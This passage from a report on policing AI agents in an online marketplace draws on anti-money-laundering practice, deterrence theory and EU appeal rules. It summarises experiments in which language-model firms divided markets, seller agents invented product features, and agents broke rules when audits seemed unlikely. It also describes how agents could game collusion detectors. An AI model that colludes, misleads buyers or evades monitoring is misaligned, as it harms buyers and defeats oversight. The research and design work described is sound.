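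US regulators are moving towards lighter penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the Federal Reserve proposed in July 2026 to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, as other agencies had in April. FinCEN had already told banks in October 2025 that they needn't document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. That paperwork had made not filing more burdensome.

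### An enforcer penalised only for misses

The marketplace could easily create the same problem. Suppose it rents its enforcer from a supplier and charges the supplier $500 for every missed violation that comes to light, but nothing for false alarms. Flagging a session costs the supplier almost nothing, so its best strategy is to flag all one million daily sessions, which lowers precision to the base rate of 0.1%. The same thing can happen if the marketplace trains its own model with a reward that penalizes only misses.

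The marketplace can fix this by charging $5 per flag, roughly what a reviewer's five minutes cost. Suppose it also audits a random 2% of unflagged sessions. If a session has probability p of containing a violation, not flagging it exposes the supplier to an expected penalty of p × 0.02 × $500, or $10 × p. The supplier should then flag a session only if p is above 50%. If the marketplace later audits 10% of unflagged sessions and keeps the $500 penalty, that threshold falls to 10% and reviewers receive many more flags. To keep the threshold at 50%, the marketplace would have to cut the penalty to $100.

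Two of Takáts's assumptions hold less well for AI enforcers. An enforcer can attach a probability to each flag, so reviewers can start with the most serious suspicions even when there are too many flags. Takáts also assumes that nobody can check later what the bank knew, but the marketplace can store the session and rerun the enforcer's model on it to see whether the enforcer inflated its scores. Both advantages require the marketplace to have access to the enforcer's model, which a supplier may refuse.

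### Pooling data across banks

A launderer can split a scheme across several banks so that no single bank sees enough of it to detect it. The shop's bank, for example, doesn't know whether the thirty customers had all received money from the same person an hour earlier. US banks are allowed to share such information, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing.

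The BIS Innovation Hub has tested pooling in two projects. Project Aurora used artificial data on domestic and international payments. According to Finextra's *BIS explores use of data tech and collaboration to combat money laundering*, the project used methods that analyse data while it stays encrypted to compare monitoring by single banks, across a country and across borders. The Hub reports up to three times the detection accuracy and 80% fewer false positives. But the baseline was separate banks using fixed rules, so some of that gain may come from replacing the rules with better models.

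Project Hertha, a joint project with the Bank of England, better isolates the value of pooling because its main comparison gave banks and the payment system equivalent models. The researchers simulated one year of activity at eight banks, with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, and added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. Banks could see everything about their own customers. The payment system saw only transactions between banks, and only their time, amount, purpose and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. Each model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

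| Who was looking | Known types of scheme | New types of scheme | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

Banks and the payment system together found about 12% more illicit accounts than banks alone, and 26% more for new types of scheme. Working together helped most with complicated schemes that involved many accounts at different banks. Banks got the best results when they learned from past investigations which of the payment system's warnings to trust.

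Labelled examples mattered more than pooling. On the payment system's data, models trained on confirmed cases found 39% of illicit accounts. Models that only flagged unusual behaviour found 6%, and 92% to 95% of their flags were false. All these results come from simulated crimes designed by experts, so real launderers may be harder to catch.

Pooling also reduces privacy, though Hertha kept the loss fairly small by withholding names from the payment system. Many real payment systems hold names and addresses. Even without them, a bank can learn something from a risk score about what its customer does elsewhere, and a mistaken score could make several banks suspicious of the same honest person. If marketplaces pooled warnings about sellers, one false alarm could likewise shut a seller out of all of them.

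### Exchanges that see every order

A stock exchange doesn't have this problem on its own market, because it records every order, including those that traders cancel. These records help it detect *spoofing*, which is trying to move the price by placing orders one intends to cancel. For example, a trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares might place orders to buy 50,000 slightly below the current price. Others see the apparent demand and bid more. The trader sells to them and cancels the large orders.

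Surveillance software can look for this sequence, but honest traders also cancel most of their orders when prices change quickly. The exchange has a record of every order but still has to infer what the trader intended. US prosecutors did not charge the trader Navinder Sarao until 2015, over spoofing that went back at least to 2010. A trader can also place false orders on one exchange and profit on another. After a sudden market crash in 2010, US regulators ordered a combined record of orders across exchanges, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

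The marketplace is more like an exchange than a bank because it sees every listing and message on its own site. It would still miss false claims that sellers make by email, and even complete records wouldn't be enough to establish whether a misleading claim was deliberate.

### Secret reports and closed accounts

US law forbids a bank to tell the people involved in a payment that it has reported them. Britain and many other countries have similar bans on "tipping off". A launderer who learned of a report could move the money or destroy records before the police arrived. The rule is hard on innocent customers. A shop might have an invoice that explains a suspicious payment, but it won't know to offer it. The bank may ask for the invoice, as long as it doesn't reveal the report.

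The secrecy also prevents banks from learning. According to Court, even bank examiners aren't allowed to know how the authorities use SARs, so they judge banks by their documentation rather than by whether their reports were any good.

A bank can also reduce its risk by closing the account. If it earns $200 a year from a customer and spends twenty hours on each investigation, closing the account is cheaper even if the customer is probably honest. Court says that inconsistent supervision has led banks to drop customers and to label ordinary ones "high risk". The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey had about 2.36 million high-risk customers in 2017. At the median bank, about 6% of these customers were the subject of a SAR, and 0.3% were the subject of a follow-up inquiry. These figures suggest that the label covers many people whom nobody has a specific reason to suspect, though they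 don't show how many accounts the banks closed.

A marketplace that pays for each investigation would face the same temptation to remove small sellers. It could reduce that temptation by treating every closure as a suspension, so that each closure would have to meet the standard of proof for suspensions.

### AI agents in triage

By 2026, regulators were encouraging banks to use AI for this work. In June, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, published *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). According to Fintech News Hong Kong, it describes how four banks built AI into transaction monitoring and the checks on new customers. In a circular to banks (HKMA, 2026), the regulator said that banks with significant operations in the city had submitted plans for adopting AI, and announced a 23 June workshop on uses of AI agents. HKMA official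 Raymond Chan said in a speech that AI now sometimes makes decisions instead of only assisting. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reports that he added that the regulator would never let a bank blame the machine for a problem.

PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* reports that Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, was also exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where large institutions trade.

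*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a language model that receives the alert, the customer's background, the relevant policy and a map of related transactions. The model has to cite its evidence and list separately what supports the suspicion, what contradicts it and what is missing. The system then changes a detail to check whether the recommendation changes sensibly. For example, suspicion of the shop should fall if the thirty payers were regular customers. In tests, 98% of the model's citations were valid. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was 0.62 for deciding which alerts to escalate. If the two were equal, the model would miss 38% of the alerts that deserved escalation, and 38% of its escalations would be unnecessary. That is accurate enough to help sort a queue, but not to close cases without a person.

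Agents can also do parts of the later investigation. *AMLBench* (2026) tests them on tracing stolen or laundered funds through blockchains, the public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The agent starts with a few clues and a time window, queries the ledger, reads the transfers returned and chooses its next query. It stops when it can submit a structured result. A bank's investigator works similarly, but has to ask other banks for records that a blockchain makes public.

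US banks that adopt new monitoring tools often have to keep the old ones running alongside them, according to Court. Running both is expensive, but it lets a bank compare them on the same payments.

### Where the comparison with policing agents breaks down

Staged review suits both banks and the marketplace because violations are rare and careful investigation is expensive. But a bank has to verify who its customers are, so a history of suspicious payments stays attached to a person or company. A launderer can recruit other people to open accounts, but this takes time and money. An operator on a site with weak registration, such as Moltbook in its first weeks, can create thousands of new agents in an afternoon. Unless the marketplace ties agents to verified operators, a case file may describe an agent that no longer exists.

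Banks also have more time. A US bank generally has 30 days to file a SAR after it detects suspicious activity. An agent that sends one message a second could send 2.6 million messages in that time. The marketplace therefore has to act before it finishes its review, for instance by hiding a listing, which alerts the seller that it is under suspicion. It could hide the listing without saying so, but honest sellers would then lose sales without knowing why, and dishonest ones could still find out by checking from a second account whether buyers see the listing.

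The biggest difference is that a bank has a legal duty to report its suspicions but doesn't decide whether the customer is guilty. Investigators can demand records from other companies, and a court decides the case. The marketplace usually has no such authority to hand its cases to, so its own staff have to find out whether a suspicion was right. This is a burden, but it lets the marketplace train its enforcer on the outcome of each case it investigates, whereas a bank may never hear what happened to most of its reports.

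## Penalties and whether they deter AI agents

Suppose the marketplace's staff confirm that the shop's agent falsely told a buyer that its battery was waterproof. A penalty can *deter* the agent, by changing what it chooses to do next time, or *contain* it, by limiting what it can do. A fine deters only if the agent or its operator expects another one, while a limit of twenty messages an hour contains the agent whether or not it knows about the limit.

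Many AI agents keep no memory between sessions, so unlike people, they don't remember being punished. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes rules for knowledge bases that agents write together and argues that penalties for such agents have to work as access controls. An agent can also return under a new name, which undermines a different set of penalties.

| Penalty | Main effect | On an agent without memory | On an agent that returns under a new name |
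|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Deterrence | Works only if the agent reads it again each session | Fails, because the new account has a clean record |
| Fine | Deterrence | Works only through the operator or repeated notices | Works up to the size of the deposit |
| Rate limit | Containment | Works | Fails if each account gets its own allowance |
| Loss of tools | Containment | Works | Fails if new accounts get the same tools |
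| Suspension | Both | Stops the agent while it lasts | Fails |
| Removal | Both | Stops the agent | Fails |
| Charge to the operator | Deterrence | Works if the operator then changes the agent | Works if the marketplace has verified the operator |

Containment limits how much harm an agent can do. An agent that sends one message a second could mislead 3,600 buyers during a one-hour review, but a limit of 20 messages an hour would reduce that to 20 buyers. An operator with 100 accounts could still reach 2,000 buyers, so the limit should apply to all of an operator's accounts combined.

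When an agent can't learn from penalties, the best deterrent is to fine its operator, who can usually remember the fine, pay it and change the agent's instructions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that this may unfairly penalise companies for behaviour they never programmed. That worry is strongest for a first violation, because after one fine the operator knows what its agent does and can replace it.

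### How large a penalty has to be

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker analysed offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. On this account, as Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, summarise it, people comply when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain from a violation. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write the condition for AI agents as

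pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from breaking the rule, p is the probability that the enforcer detects the violation and acts on it, and S is the loss the violator expects if that happens. If a misleading claim earns 100 and the enforcer catches one in five, the penalty has to be at least 100/0.2 = 500. If it catches one in a hundred, the penalty has to be at least 10,000.

The gain and the probability of detection must cover the same period. If the claim earns 100 a day and the enforcer has a 20% chance of catching it within a week, the gain is 700 and the penalty has to be 3,500. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define the gain per round but the probability over a monitoring window, so their version understates the necessary penalty whenever the window is longer than a round.

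An operator's assets limit how well rare but severe penalties can deter it, though rule-makers are tempted to use them because raising a fine costs less than improving detection. If an operator has a $200 deposit and no other assets within reach, it can't lose more than $200, so the enforcer must catch at least half of its violations to deter it from ones that gain it $100 each. Severe penalties also need a high standard of proof, which fewer violations meet. For example, if a marketplace waits for three independent monitors to agree instead of relying on one, it catches 51% of violations instead of 80%, and the penalty needed to deter a $100 gain rises from $125 to $195.

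The marketplace can also reduce the gain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends cancellation periods for high-value agreements. If the marketplace cancels the sale when it detects a false claim, the seller gives back the 100 it gained, so a further fine of 400 is enough.

Some language models seem to make this calculation. Okamoto and colleagues had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, under a rule that large purchases must come from environmentally certified vendors. Breaking the rule saved $2,400. When the instructions stated the rule firmly and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied in every trial. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied in 34% of trials. A fine of that size would deter a profit-maximiser only if an audit were certain. When a $7,200 fine was likely, the model again complied in every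 trial.

Announcing a weak penalty can be worse than announcing none. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of Israeli day-care centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents apparently treated the fine as a price. But five of the twelve models still complied in every trial that used the small fine, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

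Okamoto and colleagues suggest leaving penalty amounts out of the instructions given to models that react this way. The marketplace can't do that, because it doesn't write its sellers' instructions and they are entitled to know what they risk. It could instead publicise penalties it has already imposed. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance under a weakly worded rule rose from 8% to 92% when it was informed that another company had been fined.

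### Reputations that agents can abandon

A seller with a good reputation has something to lose even if nobody fines it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model reputation as an asset that brings in future business. At any time, an agent can either keep earning from its reputation or cheat once on a large scale and start again from a worse position.

Suppose an agent's established account earns $40 a day more than a new one, and a new account closes that gap at a steady pace over 50 days. Abandoning the old account costs the agent $1,000 in lost profit, plus perhaps $50 to set up a replacement. If the agent can take $1,500 in advance payments and deliver nothing, it profits by cheating. A $500 deposit that the marketplace keeps after a fraud would raise the loss to $1,550, just enough to make cheating unprofitable. But honest sellers also have to tie up $500, and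 Gatta and colleagues note that this cost may change how much effort they put into their service.

The calculation fails if an operator has several established accounts ready, because it can then sacrifice one with little loss. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes a similar problem with penalties on a model. A developer could change 1% of the model's parameters and release it as "Model A.1", and there is no accepted standard for when a changed model counts as a new one.

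Other sellers and platforms can make escape harder. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a system in which agents refuse to serve a penalised agent because they risk penalties themselves if they do. Arbel and colleagues suggest that businesses could share liability if they fail to check an agent's registration. Both ideas increase S, because the violator loses business everywhere, but they also increase the damage from a wrongful penalty.

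### The *Institutional AI* experiment

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published a test of penalties on language models that run competing firms. They used a *Cournot market*, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms each made two products. One firm could make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The models saw recent market data and kept notes, but couldn't message each other.

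Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that models in such a market tend to divide it, each specialising in the product it makes more cheaply. Given the demand they reported, two firms that don't cooperate would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn $1,444 a round. If each instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise from $63 to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round, so Δπ is $356 a round.

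The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions prohibited collusion and market division, with a reminder that somebody might be monitoring them. In the third, software detected signs of collusion and imposed penalties.

The penalties followed a *governance graph*, a published map of the states that a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as Active and can move to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. Other moves lead back to Active, some of them through a state called Credited. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attached each rule to a move by splitting it into six parts, following a scheme by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. The marketplace could encode its own rule in the same way:

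| Part | Rule in the experiment | Rule in the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any firm | Any seller's agent |
| Force | Must | Must not |
| Action | Choose independently | Make |
| Object | Production quantities | Misleading product claims |
| Condition | The detector finds evidence of collusion | The probability of a violation meets the standard for a warning |
| Or else | Active → Warning | Active → Warning |

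When the detector opens a case, a second program checks whether the graph allows the move from the firm's current state and whether any waiting period has passed. If so, it applies the penalty and records it in an append-only log, with a hash that identifies the graph's version. The program can make only the moves the graph lists, so the graph limits the enforcer as well as the firms.

The detector uses no language model, so a clever argument can't mislead it. It looks for firms that change output sharply in the same direction and for quantities that stay unusually similar across firms. It also measures *concentration* (the sum of the squared market shares for a product) and *specialisation* (the standard deviation of a firm's output across products, divided by the average). A firm that makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other has a specialisation of 0.88, versus 0.27 for firms that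 don't cooperate. The marketplace could use such a detector against price-fixing, but not against misleading claims.

Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce anything for several rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each model playing against itself and each of the others. These six pairings gave 90 runs per condition. They graded collusion in each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the competitive level.

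| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

With enforced penalties, severe collusion fell from 45 of the 90 runs to 5, and the average grade was lower in all six configurations. The written prohibition reduced collusion much less, and GPT-5 Mini playing against itself colluded more with the prohibition than without it.

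The enforcer issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. It also refused 244 requests for suspension because the evidence of coordination hadn't lasted long enough. The average of nearly five fines per run suggests that the threat of a penalty often failed to deter firms, and that many changed course only after paying.

### What the penalties did on their own

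The detector and the grades rely on the same two measures, concentration and specialisation, so a firm could avoid penalties and get a good grade without competing harder. If both firms make 30 units of each product, then with Lin and colleagues' numbers the price is $70, as high as when they divide the market, and each firm earns $1,500, still more than it would earn by competing. Yet the grade would be 0, because neither firm specialises. The detector might pick up the identical quantities, but they don't affect the grade. The lower profits in the third condition don't show that the firms competed harder either, since they partly reflect the fines.

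*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) makes a more basic objection to such measures. Collusion depends on how firms would react if one of them stopped cooperating, and outcomes alone can't reveal that. To test for it, a researcher could force one firm to raise its output suddenly and see whether the other retaliates. The experiment therefore shows that enforcement greatly reduced market division, but doesn't establish that it reduced collusion.

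The governed firms also received a notice every round. It listed the conduct under review, the firm's status, its rival's status and any penalties, and it advised the firm to "diversify across commodities". Following that advice directly improves the grade. One firm was last fined in round 11 but had a threat in its instructions for the next fourteen rounds. Its notice in round 25 stated a penalty rate of 100% of profits.

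Advice alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the written prohibition also named specialisation and had little effect. But that prohibition never changed, and it didn't mention fines or the firm's own record. No condition tested notices without fines or fines without notices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how prominently the fines appeared but didn't publish the results. They also never estimated the chance of detection (p), the cost of a fine (S) or the gain from breaking the rule (Δπ). If Δπ was $356 and a fine cost the firm 35% of one round's $1,800, the enforcer would have needed a 56% chance of catching the firm each round to deter it. If the fine took the full $1,800, a 20% chance would have been enough.

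Other experiments come closer to separating the effect of penalties from that of notices. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings and often invented features, even when instructed to be honest. Buyer complaints lowered a seller's rating, which reduced its sales, but this penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers invented.

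Yang and colleagues then added a note that appeared when a seller's rating fell, reminding the seller to watch its reputation and reconsider what might have lowered it. When the note stayed in the seller's instructions, the share of added features that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note shown at the same moments had no effect. They conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. That is plausible, but they never gave the reputation note to sellers who had not been penalized, so some of the effect may come from the note alone.

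Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a penalty can reduce overpricing even when AI agents aren't told about it. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. The penalty was a charge against their profits that grew with how far and how long they had overpriced. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, their average price fell from 0.569 to 0.080. A warning without a charge reduced it only to 0.242. The agents' written plans showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. But these results come from only one model, one version of its instructions and seven runs per condition.

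In a similar market, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) had a language model act as a warden that set fines. Excess profit, on a scale where 1 is the monopoly level, fell only from 0.442 to 0.393, a change well within the margin of error. The fines were generally a few per cent of profits and may have been too small to satisfy the deterrence condition.

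These results make sense together if a penalty deters an agent only when it is large enough and the agent can connect it with its own conduct. Garra's agents could compare many rounds of prices and profits, and the charge followed directly from the price they had set. Yang and colleagues' sellers had only six rounds, and a seller can lose sales for many reasons. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, the fines were large and the notices explained them, so both probably contributed. The marketplace should therefore tell the shop's agent which claim led to the penalty, and repeat this in later sessions if the agent has no memory.

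### Graduated penalties and ways back

Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, and found that lasting arrangements tend to punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more severely. A light first penalty does little damage if the enforcer is wrong, and it leaves the offender with something to lose. If the marketplace removed sellers for their first exaggeration, a seller that had already exaggerated would have no reason to avoid outright fraud.

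Escalating penalties punish first offences lightly. If each false claim earns 100 and the enforcer catches one in five, it catches an agent on the fifth false claim on average. By then the agent has gained 500, and it receives only a warning. An operator that opens a new account each time can repeat this indefinitely, so penalties should escalate according to the operator's record across all its accounts.

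A long clean record can also be a reason for a heavier penalty. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, buyers trusted highly rated sellers and were less likely to complain when one misled them. Since p is lower for such a seller, S has to be higher. Yang and colleagues set the loss of reputation at

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where c sets the overall severity, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, D is the share of buyers who complain, and τ is the share that even an honest seller can expect. With τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, a seller with 5% complaints loses nothing. At any rate above 7.5%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with none. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this formula, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty. But Yang and colleagues chose λ from an assumption about how trust reduces complaints, which a real marketplace would have to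 measure.

Severe penalties can also harm the people a rule protects. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, suspending one of the two firms left the other with a monopoly in both products. If the marketplace suspended one of only two battery sellers, buyers would likewise have only one seller left. A fine or a ban on new claims would let both keep selling.

Penalties in the governance graph could end or be reduced in several ways. Warnings and suspensions expired after a set time. A fined firm could return directly to Active if the evidence improved, or earn a credit after two clean rounds and use it to lower its fine by one level. It could hold up to three credits, which lost their value over ten rounds. These rules gave firms a reason to change course quickly instead of hiding what they were doing. But the enforcer granted only 30 credits, compared with 427 fines, so the credits can't have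 had a large effect on the result.

Letting agents recover from a penalty can also lead them to repeat the violation. In a version of Yang and colleagues' simulation where the note disappeared once the rating recovered, sellers started inventing features again. The marketplace should let a penalty expire but keep the record of it, so that the next violation counts as a second one.

Some agents break rules because they are faulty. Johnson proposes to *quarantine* such an agent, which means limiting its influence and reviewing its work separately without moving it up the scale of penalties. Errors that consistently favour one side suggest intent, while random errors suggest a fault. If the shop's agent understates battery capacities as often as it overstates them, it probably has a bug. The quarantine ends when the operator repairs the agent, or becomes an ordinary penalty if the operator takes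 too long. Johnson simulated 100 agents under the wider protocol, but the simulation never triggered the graduated penalties, so it provides no evidence about how well they work.

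## Appeals and audits of the enforcer's decisions

Sellers penalized unfairly have a reason to complain, so appeals can show the marketplace where its enforcer has punished honest sellers. Appeals reveal far less about the violations the enforcer missed. A seller that got away with a false claim won't report itself, and a buyer who believes the battery is waterproof has no reason to complain yet. To find these violations, the marketplace has to audit sessions the enforcer didn't flag.

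Most of the evidence about appeals and audits comes from content moderation, where platforms remove or restrict posts that break their rules. Platforms have automated much of this work, and European Union law requires them to publish data about it.

### Automated decisions and reversals in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each restriction to the affected user and send a record of it to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. The database lists 3.8 billion of these records from 367 platforms over six months. The platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That share may not be typical of social media, because a few shopping services file most of the records. Maynard's *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly* reports that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

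The records also have errors and gaps. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with eight platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the two conflicted for some platforms. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days.

Users can appeal to the platform first and then to an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million appeals to platforms, which reversed 30% of the appealed decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the dispute bodies. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) describes several others, including User Rights in Berlin.

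| Who reviewed the decision | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves, over two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Outside bodies, first half of 2025 | over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all cases with content to review | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, suspended accounts only | under 150 | 35% |
| User Rights, cases with a full legal review | – | 72% |

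Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user in another 7,378 cases because it never received the content from the platform. Counting these default rulings as reversals would raise its reversal rate from 59% to 88%. Most of the cases concerned suspended accounts, and some platforms said they couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension. The marketplace should therefore store the evidence for every penalty, and cancel the penalty if it can't produce that evidence on appeal.

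### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose the enforcer penalises 1,000 sellers, 100 of them wrongly, so its error rate is 10%. If 60% of the innocent sellers and 5% of the guilty ones appeal, reviewers receive 60 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. If they decide every case correctly, they reverse 60 of the 105 appealed decisions, or 57%.

If every seller's agent appeals automatically, reviewers reverse 100 of 1,000 decisions, or 10%. The reversal rate falls by 47 percentage points, although the enforcer is no more accurate. The reversal rate can also be lower than the enforcer's error rate if innocent sellers find appealing too much trouble. If 10% of innocent sellers and half of guilty ones appealed, the reversal rate would be 2%.

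There is a similar gap in the figures for Facebook removals. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 55% of those it reviewed, while Meta estimated from random samples that under 10% of removals in the third quarter of 2025 were wrong. Both figures can be right, because few users take a dispute to an outside body, and those who do probably have stronger cases than most. But Meta was assessing its own decisions, and the Centre considers human rights when it applies Meta's rules, so the two may also disagree about what the rules allow.

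To measure its enforcer's error rate, the marketplace would have to review a random sample of penalties, whether or not the sellers appealed. With a sample of 400, it could estimate an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points.

### Meta's mistaken removals

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. In January 2025 it announced that it would try to make fewer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists the changes made in the United States. The company turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more confidence before removing a post, and sometimes added more layers of review. For less severe violations, it relied more on users' reports.

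Meta says these changes halved its US mistakes by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% on a weekly basis. Meta's first worldwide figures, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), gave a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Even so, Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

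Fewer wrongful removals may mean more missed violations. Social Media Today objected that Meta was letting through material its systems could have caught and presenting this as an improvement. SMEX, a digital rights group, pointed out that Meta had also changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech. If a rule no longer covers a post, leaving it up doesn't count as a miss.

Meta measures the violations it misses by their *prevalence*, the share of views that go to violating content. Its reports show that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled, from 0.06–0.07% in late 2024 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, though Meta has repeatedly described prevalence as mostly stable. Meta attributes parts of this rise to its work on reducing mistakes, to real-world events and to new training that changed how reviewers label the samples. Without knowing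 how much the training contributed, outsiders can't tell how many more violations Meta missed. A marketplace that retrained its reviewers should have them label an old sample again, to separate a change in sellers' behaviour from a change in reviewers' standards.

Appeals can still provide early warning of failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a software bug that more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. A sudden rise in successful appeals might reveal such a failure within hours, even if it is too brief to show up in a quarterly average.

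### The Digital Services Act's steps, applied to agents

The Act's procedure has four parts, and each raises new questions when the penalised party is an AI agent.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to tell the affected user what it has restricted, the facts and the rule behind the decision, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the result. The Act defines a user as a person or an organisation, so the notice about a misleading listing goes to the shop. But before the owner reads it, the shop's AI agent could repeat the misleading claim to thousands of buyers. The marketplace should therefore also send the agent a version it can process, identifying the sentence, the rule and the action required. Detailed reasons help dishonest sellers evade detection, but the marketplace can give the facts and the rule without revealing the score that triggers a flag.

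*Internal complaint.* Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. An agent can write a complaint in seconds, so it may challenge every penalty whether or not it has a case. The marketplace could require the shop's owner to approve each complaint and allow one per decision. It should also let other affected operators appeal. If the enforcer withdraws the copywriting agent's access over the battery listing, the shop might hire another copywriter, leaving only the copywriting company with a reason to object.

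*Limits on automated review.* A platform may fully automate its first decision, but Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be made by automation alone. The Act doesn't rule out very light supervision, such as an employee approving hundreds of AI-written rulings an hour. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that people will make the final decision when users appeal against the loss of an account. But according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, many users who sent comments to the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of Meta's decisions, thought no person had been involved even on appeal.

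*Outside dispute settlement.* Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified independent body, usually for free. The body normally has up to 90 days to decide, and the platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled content as User Rights, one of these bodies, had recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%. The researchers all work for either User Rights or a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth.

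Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days per case on average. By then, the shop may have replaced its agent several times or gone out of business. An outside body can still order compensation if the marketplace has agreed to pay it, and can correct the enforcer's interpretation of a rule. But it is too slow to save sales in progress, so the marketplace has to protect those itself.

### Transactions during an appeal

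Suppose the enforcer suspends the shop's agent while 40 buyers are waiting for batteries they have paid for. Cancelling the orders would hurt buyers who are happy with their purchase and, if the shop is innocent, the shop too. Completing them as usual might send buyers a product they wouldn't have chosen if they had known the facts. The marketplace could hold the payments, tell the buyers which claim is in dispute, and let each of them cancel or go ahead.

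If the enforcer acts before a review, it should use measures that are easy to reverse and can leave permanent ones until afterward. Suppose a misleading listing costs buyers $300 a day and hiding an honest one costs the shop $100 a day. By the earlier formula for the standard of proof, the enforcer should hide the listing when the probability of a violation exceeds 100/(100 + 300), or 25%. It can leave a fine until after the appeal, because the deposit will still be there. It should also wait until then to remove the seller permanently, since the shop may lose its customers for good.

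The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* describes the first Meta account ban that the Board reviewed. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images threatening a journalist with violence. The Board agreed with the permanent ban but criticised Meta for not reviewing the threats promptly and for having no option between a permanent ban and letting ordinary penalties accumulate. It suggested a long but temporary suspension for cases with mitigating factors. Hiding the posts immediately and deciding about the account later would have protected the journalist without rushing the ban.

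The enforcer may use reversible measures too freely, and hiding a listing for two months is almost as bad for the shop as removing it permanently. The marketplace could make each measure expire after 48 hours unless a person renews it.

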